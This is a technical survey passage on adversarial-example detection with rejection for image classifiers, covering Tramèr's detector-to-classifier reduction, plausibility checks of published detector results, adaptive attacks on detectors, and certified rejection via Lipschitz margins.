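Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The table lists the eight with CIFAR-10 results, including those by Miller and colleagues (2019) and Ma and Liu (2019). Accuracies are in per cent, and those in the third column are lower bounds.

| Detector | Distance ε | Classifier accuracy implied at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | L2, 1.7 | 90 | 66 |
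| Feinman and colleagues | L2, 2.7 | 43 | 36 |
| Miller and colleagues | L2, 2.9 | 75 | 30 |
| Raghuram and colleagues | L2, 4.0 | 56 | 10 |
| Ma and Liu | L∞, 4/255 | 96 | 85 |
| Roth and colleagues | L∞, 8/255 | 66 | 79 |
| Lee and colleagues | L∞, 20/255 | 81 | 59 |
| Li and colleagues | L∞, 26/255 | 80 | 44 |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the reported figures implied a classifier more robust than any that Tramèr could find. None of the papers mentioned this. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which fits most of them, but for three of the twelve the margin was below ten percentage points. One of these, an ImageNet detector, implied a robust accuracy of 7%, while the best classifier reached 5%.

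In the audit, Tramèr also reads broad claims into some of the papers. Most of them had tested only fixed attacks, but he treats their detection rates as claims about every possible attack. Catching 95% of the attacks in a detector's own test implies nothing remarkable about classification. The contradiction arises only if the authors or their readers take that result as evidence of robustness in general.

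Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector works, because the check can identify implausibly high claims but a modest claim can also be false. The noise test by Roth and colleagues is one of the two that passed, because its claim of 66% was lower than the 79% that classifiers had reached. Yet Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to 0% by copying the logits of ordinary images.

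### The comparison with current classifiers

Robust classifiers have improved since the audit. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks them by accuracy under AutoAttack and any stronger attacks researchers have found. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ distance of 8/255, in per cent. The last row comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), which was not on the leaderboard in April 2026.

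| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 44.0 |
| Best entry from 2020 | 91.1 | 65.9 |
| Best entry from 2021 | 92.2 | 66.6 |
| Best entry from 2023 | 93.3 | 71.1 |
| Best entry from 2024 | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| Wu and colleagues | 95.8 | 75.0 |

All but the first of these classifiers used some form of adversarial training. Later attacks sometimes lower these figures. For example, the leaderboard's second-ranked entry scored 75.3% under AutoAttack but 73.1% under an attack that accounted for its unusual layers.

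Several audited detectors imply higher robust accuracy than even the newest classifiers achieve. The Mahalanobis detector by Lee and colleagues implies a network with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255. Robust accuracy cannot rise as the distance grows, so that network would have at least 81% at 8/255, but the highest figure in the table is 75.0%. For the same reason, no network in the table can reach the 80% at 13/255 implied by Li and colleagues' generative classifier. Yin and colleagues' result implies 90% at an L2 distance of 0.85, but Wu and colleagues reached 86.1% at the easier distance of 0.5. Ma and Liu's result implies 96% at 2/255, which the network in the last row would match only if attacks of this size barely reduced its accuracy.

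At large L2 distances, however, the audit used classifiers weaker than the best available. MadryLab, an academic research group, published test results with its *robustness* software library in 2019. One of its networks, trained on changes of up to 1.0, had 18% robust accuracy at distance 2, while another, trained on changes of up to 0.5, had 5%. The network behind Tramèr's 10% had probably also been trained on smaller changes. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proved an accuracy of 19% at distance 2, which no stronger attack can lower.

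A better baseline therefore narrows the gap for Raghuram and colleagues' detector from 46 percentage points to 37, but the detector's claimed results remain implausible. The baseline matters more for the density and dropout detector by Feinman and colleagues, whose results imply a robust accuracy of 43% at distance 1.35. MadryLab's stronger network had a robust accuracy of 53% at distance 1 and 18% at distance 2, and linear interpolation gives about 40% at 1.35. A current network trained for that distance might well reach 43%, in which case the check would no longer count against this detector, although Carlini and Wagner's attacks still do.

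Classifiers' robust accuracy also appears to have an upper limit. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the source of the leaderboard's top entry, predicts that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90% as computing power grows. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on attacked images, because some of the images no longer matched their original labels. A detector that achieved more than 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 16/255 would imply a classifier more accurate than the people in that study.

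### Does unlimited computing time make robustness easier?

In the detector-to-classifier construction, the search for an accepted input can be enormous. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can change by up to four brightness steps in either direction, the search covers up to 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with 2,932 digits. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, say the construction takes too much computation to deploy and propose a faster certified detector.

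But the search can stop at the first accepted input it finds within ε/2 of x̂, because if the detector is robust, every such input has the right label. A gradient search might find one quickly, which would make the classifier practical, though there is no guarantee that it will for a neural network.

People easily recognise slightly altered images, so most researchers already assume that robust classifiers exist in principle. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that a working detector is unlikely. The sceptical argument also needs the premise that unlimited time to label each image would not make a robust classifier much easier to build from the same training data. Tramèr has evidence for this premise but no proof.

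Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for an artificial task with two overlapping clouds of points, robust classification requires more training examples than ordinary classification, however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but the robustness doesn't carry over to new images. More training examples help with that, which suggests a shortage of data, although a method that uses far more computing time on each new image might still make better use of the same examples.

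Some defences use extra computation to clean up each image or adjust the network before answering. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) reports that Croce and colleagues tested such defences with adaptive attacks in 2022. None was more robust than an ordinary fixed network, and all were slower. These defences used far less computation than an exhaustive search would, so the result supports Tramèr's premise only indirectly.

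There is also evidence on the other side. Researchers have designed artificial classification tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no fast algorithm can find one. Tramèr considers these tasks unnatural and points out that human vision is both fast and robust. Gluch and colleagues proved a stronger result about computation done after the input arrives. They constructed a task in which each question has many valid answers, and a correct answer must extend a long chain of calculations beyond the part given in the question.

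A fixed model contains only as much of this chain as its training could produce. The attacker feeds the model its own answers, encrypted to hide their position in the chain, until the model fails. A defender who keeps computing after receiving the question can still answer it. With a training budget of S steps, roughly √S extra steps per batch of questions are enough to resist attacks that defeat every fixed model of limited size trained on that budget. The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions.

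This shows that extra time can increase robustness on some tasks. It doesn't refute Tramèr's premise for images, because the task is artificial, involves generating answers instead of choosing labels, and lets the attacker send any input. Gluch and colleagues state that Tramèr's reduction doesn't apply in their setting. They also cite experiments by Zaremba and colleagues (2025), in which language models that spent longer reasoning better resisted many, but not all, kinds of attack.

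Recent progress on CIFAR-10 also shows that researchers can use computing power to produce something that works like extra data. The leading classifiers train on synthetic images from generative models, 300 million of them for the leaderboard's top entry. Wu and colleagues measured the effect by changing only the mixture of training images. Robust accuracy under a 40-step gradient attack was 56.9% with real images alone and 73.8% when nine tenths of the images were synthetic. But researchers use this computing power during training, while Tramèr's constructed classifier has extra time only when it labels an image and can't use that time to learn anything new.

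The premise looks reasonable for small changes to images. It supports treating a surprising detector result as a likely error, but it can't replace an attack that breaks the detector.

### What a factor of two is worth

Rejection can still be useful despite the theorem, because doubling the distance can matter a great deal. MadryLab's network for L∞ changes has an estimated robust accuracy of 53.3% at 8/255 and 17.6% at 16/255, based on a 100-step attack. The classifier-to-detector construction would turn it into a detector whose robust accuracy with rejection is 53.3% at 16/255, three times the classifier's robust accuracy at that distance. A network trained specifically for 16/255 would narrow the difference.

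The detector would also reject many ordinary images. MadryLab's network labels 87.0% of unaltered images correctly, but with the detector, only 53.3% would be both accepted and labeled correctly. Rejecting so many may be acceptable if a person can easily check the rejected images, but not if the system must act on most of its inputs.

The figures for certified defences fit the factor of two closely. Tramèr compares a classifier with a proven robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255 to a detector with 37% at 8/255. The detector is also fast, so for this pair the advantage is available in practice, without an impossibly long search.

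Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, apply the classifier-to-detector construction in a different setting, called transduction, where the system receives the whole batch of unlabeled, possibly altered test images before it chooses a model. The system then looks for a classifier whose labels are stable around those images, and rejects an image if a change of ε/3 could alter its label.

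The number line shows why a third of the distance can be enough. If ε is 3, an attacker can move an input from 0 to 3. If the classifier correctly labels everything within 1 of the point 1, it is right from 0 to 2. The detector accepts the input at 3 only if everything from 2 to 4 has the same label. The point 2 is in both ranges, so any label the detector accepts must be right.

This argument assumes that a classifier perfectly robust at 2ε/3 exists. The corresponding proof for transduction without rejection assumes one that is robust at 2ε, three times as far. However, the system has no access to the unaltered input, so it has to look for a classifier that is stable over a wider region. It may not find one, and the guarantee applies only if it does.

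The full construction is too slow to use, so Palumbo and colleagues tested a simpler method based on it. It reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best classifier they cite. The comparison favours their system because it may reject altered images and the classifier may not. By Tramèr's rule, a fairer benchmark would be a classifier at 4/255, where the best figure was already about 79%. Even that comparison is inexact, because their method has access to the test batch. The result is believable partly because it doesn't imply a breakthrough. It suggests rejection can bring moderate gains without contradicting the theorem.

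### Attacks without a suitable distance

The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and some realistic attacks aren't defined by one. An adversarial patch is a region of the image, such as a sticker on a road sign, that the attacker can fill with anything. The usual limit is on the patch's size. Two patches that are each within this limit can exceed it when combined, for instance if one covers the top left corner and the other the bottom right.

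This breaks the detector-to-classifier construction. The altured image x̂ differs from the original by one patch, and an accepted image x′ found by the search may differ from x̂ by another. The detector's guarantee doesn't cover images with two patches, so it may accept x′ with a wrong label.

Measuring distance as a number of fixed-size patches would restore the triangle inequality. A detector that withstands any two patches would then yield a classifier that withstands any one. But most patch defences consider only a single patch, and a count of one cannot be halved. For those defences, the theorem does not establish how much easier detection is than classification.

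## Does training against adaptive attacks make rejection robust?

Classifiers owe most of their robust accuracy to adversarial training. Tramèr's theorem suggests that robust rejection is about as hard to achieve as robust classification, so researchers have tried the same remedy. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimise

average over training examples of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ)],

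where L is the loss for the correct label y. The maximum stands for an attack that the training program runs afresh against the current network at every step. When a system may also reject, its designer has to decide what the right response to x + δ is. It could be the correct label, a rejection, or any label with low confidence.

### One detector per class

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, chose rejection and trained a separate detector network for each class. The detector for "dog" has to accept ordinary dogs and reject everything else, including a cat that an attacker has altered. Its training minimises

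average over other animals of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(h(x + δ), reject)] + average over dogs of loss(h(x), accept),

where h is the detector's output. The training attack alters only the other animals, hence "asymmetrical". The system consults the "dog" detector only when the chosen label is "dog", and an attacker who wants that label to be wrong has to start from some other animal.

Yin and colleagues built two systems from these detectors. In the integrated system, an ordinary classifier assigns the label, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the input. The generative system uses only the detectors. It assigns the label whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the input if that score is low.

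The detectors looked robust in the original tests. On CIFAR-10, the AUC of the two detectors tested fell by less than half a percentage point when the attack used 500 steps instead of 20. Evading detection took an average L2 change of 1.5, compared with 1.1 for the dropout detector that Carlini and Wagner had found hardest to break.

However, the adaptive attack on the integrated system had a flaw. It first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest detector score among all the wrong labels. If the classifier classified an altered cat as a dog, the attack might raise the "fox" detector's score, even though the system would check only the "dog" detector.

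"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020), which re-examined thirteen defences, corrected the original attack on the integrated system by choosing a wrong label in advance. The new attack made the classifier output that label, then raised the score of the matching detector. It tried all nine wrong labels, with 100 steps for each. At ε = 8/255 and a 5% false-positive rate, the system's robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. The original attack on the generative system could raise every detector's score together, which leaves the label unchanged. A corrected attack lowered that system's robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

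Attacks with more steps and ten restarts lowered these figures by only about one more point, so the remaining robustness is probably real. But 37% is lower than the 46.9% reached by the single adversarially trained classifier that Yin and colleagues used for comparison, which rejects nothing. The detectors fell short even though the measure counts a rejected attack as a success for the defence. They may be less robust because the "cat" detector never trains on altered cats, so it doesn't learn to keep its score high when an attacker tries to lower it.

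### Low confidence on attacked images

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, kept a single network and taught it to be less confident as the attack gets larger. For an image with a change δ, the network learns to output the mixture

λ × (all probability on the correct label) + (1 − λ) × (equal probability on every label),

where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖/ε))^ρ.

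For an unaltered image, λ is 1 and the network learns to be fully confident. At the largest permitted change, λ is 0 and the network learns to spread its probability evenly across the classes. The exponent ρ sets how fast confidence falls. With ρ = 10, a change of half the permitted size reduces λ to 0.001. The training attack searches for the change that makes the network most confident in a wrong label, and training minimizes the loss on the resulting images plus the ordinary loss on unaltered ones.

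The method is meant to keep confidence low for perturbations larger than those used in training, and for other types of perturbation, so that a threshold on the highest softmax probability rejects attacks that were not in the training data. The training task is also easier than in ordinary adversarial training, because the network doesn't have to classify heavily altered images correctly.

### Two coupled scores

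In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a second score alongside the classifier. They started from true confidence, their name for the probability that the network gives to the correct label, which ConfidNet is also trained to predict. When the highest softmax probability exceeds 0.5, true confidence is above 0.5 if the decision is right and below 0.5 if it is wrong, whether or not an attacker has altered the input.

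Since the system doesn't know the correct label, it has to estimate true confidence. The estimate, called rectified confidence, is

highest softmax probability × A(x),

where a small extra network computes A(x), a number between 0 and 1, from the classifier's features. Ideally A(x) is the true confidence divided by the highest softmax probability, which is exactly 1 for a right decision. Both networks train together on attacked images, and the objective adds to the classification loss a term that pulls rectified confidence toward true confidence.

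Pang and colleagues prove that the two scores together can separate right from wrong decisions even if A(x) is slightly off. If the error in A(x) is at most ξ/2 and the system first rejects every decision with a softmax probability below 1/(2 − ξ), rectified confidence is above 0.5 for every remaining right decision and below 0.5 for every remaining wrong one.

For example, if A(x) is off by at most 0.1, then ξ is 0.2 and the first threshold is 0.56. Suppose two decisions, one right and one wrong, each have a softmax probability of 0.6. For the right decision, the ideal A(x) is 1 and the actual value is at least 0.9, so rectified confidence is at least 0.54. For the wrong decision, the correct label has a probability of at most 0.4. The ideal A(x) is then at most 0.67 and the actual value at most 0.77, so rectified confidence is at most 0.46.

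The proof doesn't rule out an attacker finding an input on which A(x) is off by more than 0.1. Pang and colleagues estimate that learning A(x) to this precision is comparable to a classification task with ten labels, so learning it robustly should be roughly as hard as learning a robust classifier. In their tests, only about half of the adversarial images met the conditions of the proof.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for rectified confidence used alone and for the highest softmax probability. Each figure is the percentage of accepted decisions that are correct when the threshold rejects at most 5% of correct decisions. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for an image and its altered version. The attacks do not take the score into account, and the one in the last column targets each wrong label in turn.

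| Training | Score | Unaltered | L∞, 8/255 | L∞, 16/255 | L2, 128/255 | L∞, 8/255, each wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Softmax | 86.5 | 57.3 | 34.8 | 69.1 | – |
| Adversarial | Rectified | 86.9 | 58.2 | 35.3 | 70.2 | 56.2 |
| TRADES | Softmax | 86.1 | 57.6 | 37.6 | 67.9 | 53.7 |
| TRADES | Rectified | 86.5 | 58.5 | 38.1 | 69.0 | 54.8 |
| Confidence-calibrated | Softmax | 92.4 | 51.7 | 45.1 | 67.1 | 34.2 |
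| Confidence-calibrated | Rectified | 94.1 | 53.9 | 48.0 | 68.0 | 36.5 |

Rectified confidence helped in every comparison, but usually by about one percentage point. Some of that gain may come from the extra training rather than the second score. In one comparison under a ten-step attack, the jointly trained network apparently did just as well with its plain softmax probability (58.5%) as with rectified confidence (58.4%).

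Confidence-calibrated training gave the best accuracy on unaltered images, but the last column casts doubt on its apparent advantage at the doubled budget. An attack that tried each wrong label reduced its accuracy to 34.2% at 8/255. Every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so the 45.1% accuracy at 16/255 must overstate robustness. The same attack reduced the accuracy of TRADES by only four points.

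Pang and colleagues also ran attacks with five losses that lowered accuracy and raised rectified confidence together, and report that their method still beat the alternatives. In another test, fooling the classifier alone took an average L2 change of 0.87, while fooling both the classifier and the score took 3.28. However, the second attack counted as successful only if the score exceeded the median for the training images. Half of the training images would fail that test, and a real attacker only has to pass the system's threshold, so 3.28 is probably much more than an attacker needs.

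### Charging for unnecessary rejections

Robust accuracy with rejection does not penalize a system for rejecting an altered image, however slight the alteration. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) that many slightly altered images could still get a correct label. They assign a loss ℓ(d) to rejecting an image with a change of size d, where ℓ never rises as d grows. Accepting a wrong label gives a loss of 1, and the attacker chooses the permitted change that maximizes the loss.

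Assigning each rejection a loss based on how much the image was altered covers both usual measures. If every rejection has a loss of 1, the result is ordinary robust accuracy. If rejecting an unaltered image has a loss of 1 and all other rejections have a loss of 0, the result is robust accuracy with rejection. A designer might instead assign a loss of 1 to rejecting images changed by up to 2/255 and 0 to rejecting those changed by more.

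Chen and colleagues train a classifier adversarially. At test time, their system runs a short gradient attack on each input and rejects the input if its label changes within a small radius, which is similar to Tramèr's construction of a detector from a classifier. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the total loss by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods, for several choices of ℓ.

### A separate network to check the label

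Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far tried to avoid this by leaving the classifier unchanged and training a second network, the verifier, to check its labels. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. It scores each decision by the probability it gives to the classifier's label, and the system rejects the decision if that score falls in the lowest 5% of scores for ordinary images with the same label.

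During training, an attack picks a wrong label r for each image and searches for a change, within an L∞ budget of 8/255, that minimises

classifier's loss for r − verifier's loss for the correct label + 0.05 × signature penalty.

The first two terms make the classifier answer r and the verifier lose track of the correct label. The signature penalty is small when the classifier's internal activations resemble those of ordinary images of class r, so this term imitates a feature-matching attack. The verifier then learns to minimise

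loss on the ordinary image + 1.5 × loss on the attacked image + 0.5 × difference from the classifier's output on the ordinary image,

where both losses use the correct label. The verifier is thus essentially an adversarially trained classifier, and it pays the usual price. Its own accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 85.7%, compared with 93.4% for the classifier it checks.

The table gives bypass rates, the percentage of successful attacks on the classifier that the detector accepted. Each attack took the detector into account. The last column shows the range across the softmax, energy, Mahalanobis and activation scores.

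| Images | Verifier, L∞ 8/255 | Verifier, L2 3.0 | Four standard scores, L∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2 | 95.6 | 98.0–100 |
| SVHN | 56.9 | 94.5 | 97.0–98.6 |
| STL-10 | 51.3 | 37.6 | 99.7–100 |

Under L∞ attacks, the verifier was far harder to bypass than the standard scores, and two L∞ attacks not used in training had nearly the same bypass rates. The improvement came from training against the detector-aware attack. Without that training, the bypass rate in a CIFAR-10 test rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. The signatures did not help against attacks. Removing them lowered the bypass rate on CIFAR-10 from 57.2% to 51.1%, but made the verifier less accurate on ordinary images.

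The classifier labels about 93% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but the attacks fooled it almost every time. If the verifier stops 43% of those attacks, the whole system's robust accuracy with rejection is about 40%, which is no better than ordinary adversarially trained classifiers achieve without rejecting anything. The true figure is probably lower, because each attack targeted only one wrong label, chosen in advance. Trying all nine wrong labels made the attack on Yin and colleagues' detectors much stronger.

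The L2 results seem to reflect the size of the changes as well as a failure to transfer to another kind of change. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the L∞ budget used in training allows an L2 distance of at most about 1.7, while the L2 attack could move an image by 3.0. Full-size STL-10 photographs have 27,648 values, so the training budget allows an L2 distance of about 5.2, more than the L2 attack's 3.0. If the networks received the photographs at full size, this would explain why the verifier did better on STL-10. Separating the effect of size from that of the distance measure would require an L2 test on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1.7 or less.

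### Consistency between layers

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) did not train their detector on attacks, but they also combined it with adversarially trained classifiers. The detector relies on how a small change to an image grows as it passes through the network. Across 12 combinations of network and image collection, changes made by attacks grew abnormally fast between at least two neighbouring layers in 87.5% of images, compared with 3.6% for harmless changes such as cropping, flipping and random noise.

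The detector can't measure this growth directly, because it never sees the unaltered image. It uses two substitutes. For the first, small extra networks learn from ordinary images to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last one. If an attack makes a cat look like a dog only in the last layers, the reconstructed early features will resemble a dog's while the actual ones still resemble a cat's. The recovery score is

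(concentration of the reconstruction errors in a few layers) × log(average error).

The second score compares how much slight, learned changes to the image alter the output with how much they alter the internal features. It is high when the label is unusually unstable.

To combine the scores, the system finds where each one ranks among ordinary images, converts the rank into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, and adds the squares. An image at the 99th percentile on one score and in the middle on the other gets 2.33² + 0² = 5.4. Because of the squaring, unusually low scores raise suspicion as well as unusually high ones.

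Against most fixed attacks on CIFAR-10, the combined score had an AUC above 95%. Yun and colleagues then ran an attack that minimised

−(classifier's loss) + λ × combined score

over 50 steps at ε = 8/255. At a 5% false-positive rate, only 21% to 23% of the images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly survived. The attack was strongest at λ = 1, the largest value they tried, so a larger one might do still more damage.

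They also tested whether fooling the classifier conflicts with evading the recovery score. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. On unaltered images the median was −0.03, so there was hardly any conflict. On 1,000 images from a successful attack on the classifier alone, the median was −0.76 and the cosine was negative for 99.8%, so a step that strengthened the wrong label usually made the recovery score more suspicious.

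This conflict slows an attack that adds the two aims together but doesn't rule out success. The orthogonal attack removes the part of a step that harms evasion, which at a cosine of −0.76 still leaves about 65% of the step's length. The images in this test were also already misclassified, so an attack with selective steps would lower only the detector's score, giving up some of the wrong label's lead if necessary.

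Adversarial training could help this detector by making it harder to change a network's last layers without changing its earlier ones. Yun and colleagues paired the detector with three adversarially trained classifiers and report these figures under their own adaptive attack, in per cent:

| Robust accuracy of the classifier alone | With the detector |
|---|---|
| 6.8 | 77.4 |
| 12.7 | 74.6 |
| 55.9 | 83.1 |

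In the last row, the detector caught about 62% of the attacks that fooled the classifier. That would be a much larger gain than any other method achieved, but Yun and colleagues don't state the false-positive rate for these figures. The first two classifiers were hardly robust on their own, but the detector brought them to about 75%. With an ordinary classifier, the detector came close to that level only when it also rejected half of all ordinary images, so the 83.1% may depend on a similarly strict threshold. Without the false-positive rate, we can't use Tramèr's plausibility check to tell whether the claim is believable.

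Yun and colleagues do report the false-positive rate in another test with an adversarially trained classifier. At 5%, the system withstood the attack on 93% of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly beforehand. Raising the false-positive rate to 50% increased this only to 96%, so the threshold made little difference. This may be because the attack concentrated on the detector and seldom fooled the classifier. A test with selective steps, more restarts and each wrong label as a target would show whether that happened. Yun and colleagues list stronger detector-aware attacks and restarts as future work.

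The detector is also sensitive to ordinary changes in image quality. With a threshold set for 5% false positives, it rejected 35% of harmless images with added random noise and 79% of pixelated ones. Resetting the threshold using images with the same change brought both rates back to about 5%, but the operator has to know in advance which change to expect.

### Does higher robust accuracy bring better ranking?

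A simpler option is to train a classifier adversarially and reject its least confident decisions. This works best if training makes the classifier both harder to fool and less confident when an attack does fool it. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) tested whether these two improvements go together. They compared six existing forms of adversarial training and one of their own on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the same networks and training budget for each method.

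Their own method, evidential adversarial training, has the network output an amount of evidence for each label. Adding 1 to each amount gives a list of numbers α, and a label's probability is its share of their total. For "cat", "dog" and "fox", the lists (8, 1, 1) and (80, 10, 10) both give "cat" a probability of 0.8, but the second represents far more evidence. Training minimises

loss on the unaltered image + β × difference between log α for the unaltered image and log α for the attacked one,

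where the attack looks for the change that makes this difference largest. Comparing logarithms penalises shifts in the amount of evidence as well as in the probabilities. The reliability score, however, is the entropy of the probabilities alone. It is the same for both lists, so the total evidence affects rejection only through its influence on training.

The main measure is the share of all inputs that the system accepts and mislabels, averaged over all coverage levels. It depends on accuracy as well as ranking. If e is the error rate, a perfect ranking gives e²/2 and a random one gives e/2. The table shows CIFAR-10 results in per cent under AutoAttack at 8/255, for models trained with the basic set of random image changes. The last column is the measured value minus e²/2, which is the part due to imperfect ranking.

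| Training | Robust accuracy | Accepted errors, averaged | Excess over a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 51.6 | 12.3 | 0.6 |
| Adversarial, with weight perturbation | 53.6 | 11.6 | 0.9 |
| TRADES | 52.9 | 12.8 | 1.7 |
| TRADES, with weight perturbation | 55.9 | 11.3 | 1.5 |
| IKL-AT | 56.2 | 11.3 | 1.7 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 50.4 | 14.0 | 1.7 |
| Evidential | 55.4 | 10.7 | 0.7 |

Robust accuracy is a poor guide to how well a classifier rejects its own errors. TRADES was more accurate under attack than plain adversarial training, but it let through more errors on average because it was worse at ranking them below correct predictions. IKL-AT, a refinement of TRADES, had the highest robust accuracy but was among the worst at this ranking.

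Evidential training let through the fewest errors under all four sets of random image changes that Sournac and colleagues tried. In this table, its advantage over plain adversarial training comes from making fewer errors, since plain adversarial training ranked errors slightly better. With AutoAugment, a more varied set of image changes, evidential training also ranked errors better, with an excess of 0.7 against 1.1.

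All of these rankings would probably look worse against a determined attacker. AutoAttack does not target the score, and it returns the unaltered image whenever it fails, so the correct decisions in such a test are on clean images, which usually get high confidence. For Pang and colleagues' system, rejection raised the accuracy of accepted decisions from 48.6% to 84.3% under AutoAttack, but accepted decisions were only 58% accurate under a gradient attack that altered every image.

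Even so, with risk limited to 5%, three of the strongest earlier methods could accept only 18% to 26% of inputs under AutoAttack.

### What rejection is worth after adversarial training

Chow's costs can be used to roughly compare the benefits of adversarial training with the lost accuracy on ordinary inputs. Pang and colleagues tested the same kind of network after ordinary training and after adversarial training, and rejected decisions with a low softmax probability. The table converts their CIFAR-10 percentages into decisions per 1,000 inputs, assuming that the system rejects exactly 5% of the correct decisions in each case. An accepted error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2.

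| Training and inputs | Errors before rejection | Errors accepted | Right decisions rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unaltered | 46 | 15 | 48 | 31 |
| Ordinary, attacked | 998 | about 998 | 0 | about 998 |
| Adversarial, unaltered | 173 | 113 | 41 | 134 |
| Adversarial, attacked | 464 | 380 | 27 | 403 |

Most of the improvement comes from adversarial training, which cuts the errors under attack from 998 to 464. Rejection removes another 84, about 18% of those that remain. With the penalty for rejections included, the total falls from 464 to 403. Rejecting inputs by their true confidence would have let through only about 65 errors, so a much better score is possible in principle.

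On unaltered images with rejection, the adversarially trained network incurs a penalty of 134 per 1,000 inputs, compared with 31 for the ordinary network. Rejection does not make up for the accuracy lost to adversarial training, since the ordinary network's penalty would be only 46 even without rejection. If all errors do equal harm, the adversarially trained system is better only when attackers alter more than about 15% of the inputs. The attack used here took ten steps and ignored the score, so a stronger one would raise this break-even share. If one successful attack does as much harm as 100 ordinary errors, the share drops to about one input in 600.

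## What can be proved about an accepted decision?

A certificate is a proof that no change to the input within the perturbation budget can alter a given decision. A stronger attack may lower the measured accuracy of adversarially trained systems, but it cannot overturn a certificate. A certified decision may still be wrong. Some methods prove that a label is stable, others prove a limit on how often errors occur, and a few prove that a label is correct, under assumptions that neural networks rarely meet.

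### Accepting only stable decisions

Suppose that moving an input by a distance d changes the difference between any two logits by at most Kd. The number K is then a Lipschitz constant for those differences. Let z₁ be the highest logit and z₂ the second highest. The system accepts the decision if

z₁ − z₂ > Kε

and rejects it otherwise. The top label leads every other label by at least z₁ − z₂, and a change of size ε or less can reduce each lead by at most Kε. If the condition holds, the top label therefore stays on top whatever the attacker does within the budget. For the cat with logits 4, 2 and 1, a K of 8 gives the same radius as in the earlier linear example, so the system accepts the decision for any ε below 0.25.

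This condition does not depend on the true label. An image of a dog that produces the logits 4, 2 and 1 is labelled "cat" and gets the same certificate. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such a certificate establishes stability, not correctness, so a model that is confidently wrong about an input remains so throughout the certified region.

The condition still limits what an attacker can achieve. Suppose an attacker changes an image x into x̂, at most ε away. If the system accepts x̂, the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε of x̂, including x, so the accepted label is the one the classifier would have given x. In the example with 1,000 inputs and 80 errors, an attacker may get all 80 errors accepted, including some that the system would otherwise have rejected, but cannot get any other errors accepted.

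The attacker can also make the system reject an input it would otherwise accept. To rule this out, the gap must exceed 2Kε, because a permitted change can shrink the gap by up to Kε and the system accepts only if more than Kε remains. For the cat, this requires ε to be below 0.125.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) builds the condition into the network as an extra output. This output equals the second-highest logit plus the most that the top label's lead could shrink, and the network rejects an input when the extra output is the largest. The extra label is never the correct answer in training, so the loss penalises correct decisions too close to a boundary as well as wrong ones. On MNIST, the network gave 63% of test digits a correct label that no L2 change of up to 1.58 could alter.

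Leino and colleagues also prove that certificates of radius ε/2 are enough to ensure that no two inputs within ε of each other get different accepted labels. This halves the required gap but gives less protection. In the earlier number-line example, the boundary between "cat" and "dog" is at 1.5. Suppose an attacker who can move inputs by up to 1 moves a cat from 1.2 to 2.2. Everything within 0.5 of 2.2 is "dog", so a system with certificates of radius 0.5 accepts the wrong label, while a system with certificates of radius 1 rejects the input. The proof still holds because the radius-0.5 system would have rejected the unaltered cat.

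### Finding a usable constant

The simplest way to find K is to multiply together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance. If three layers each have a factor of 2, the product is 8. The true constant may be only 4, because the layers may not all stretch the same direction most. The cat's certificate would reach to 0.5 with K = 4 but reaches only to 0.25 with K = 8, so a system that used the product and had ε = 0.4 would reject the cat unnecessarily. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) gives the same warning about networks of this type.

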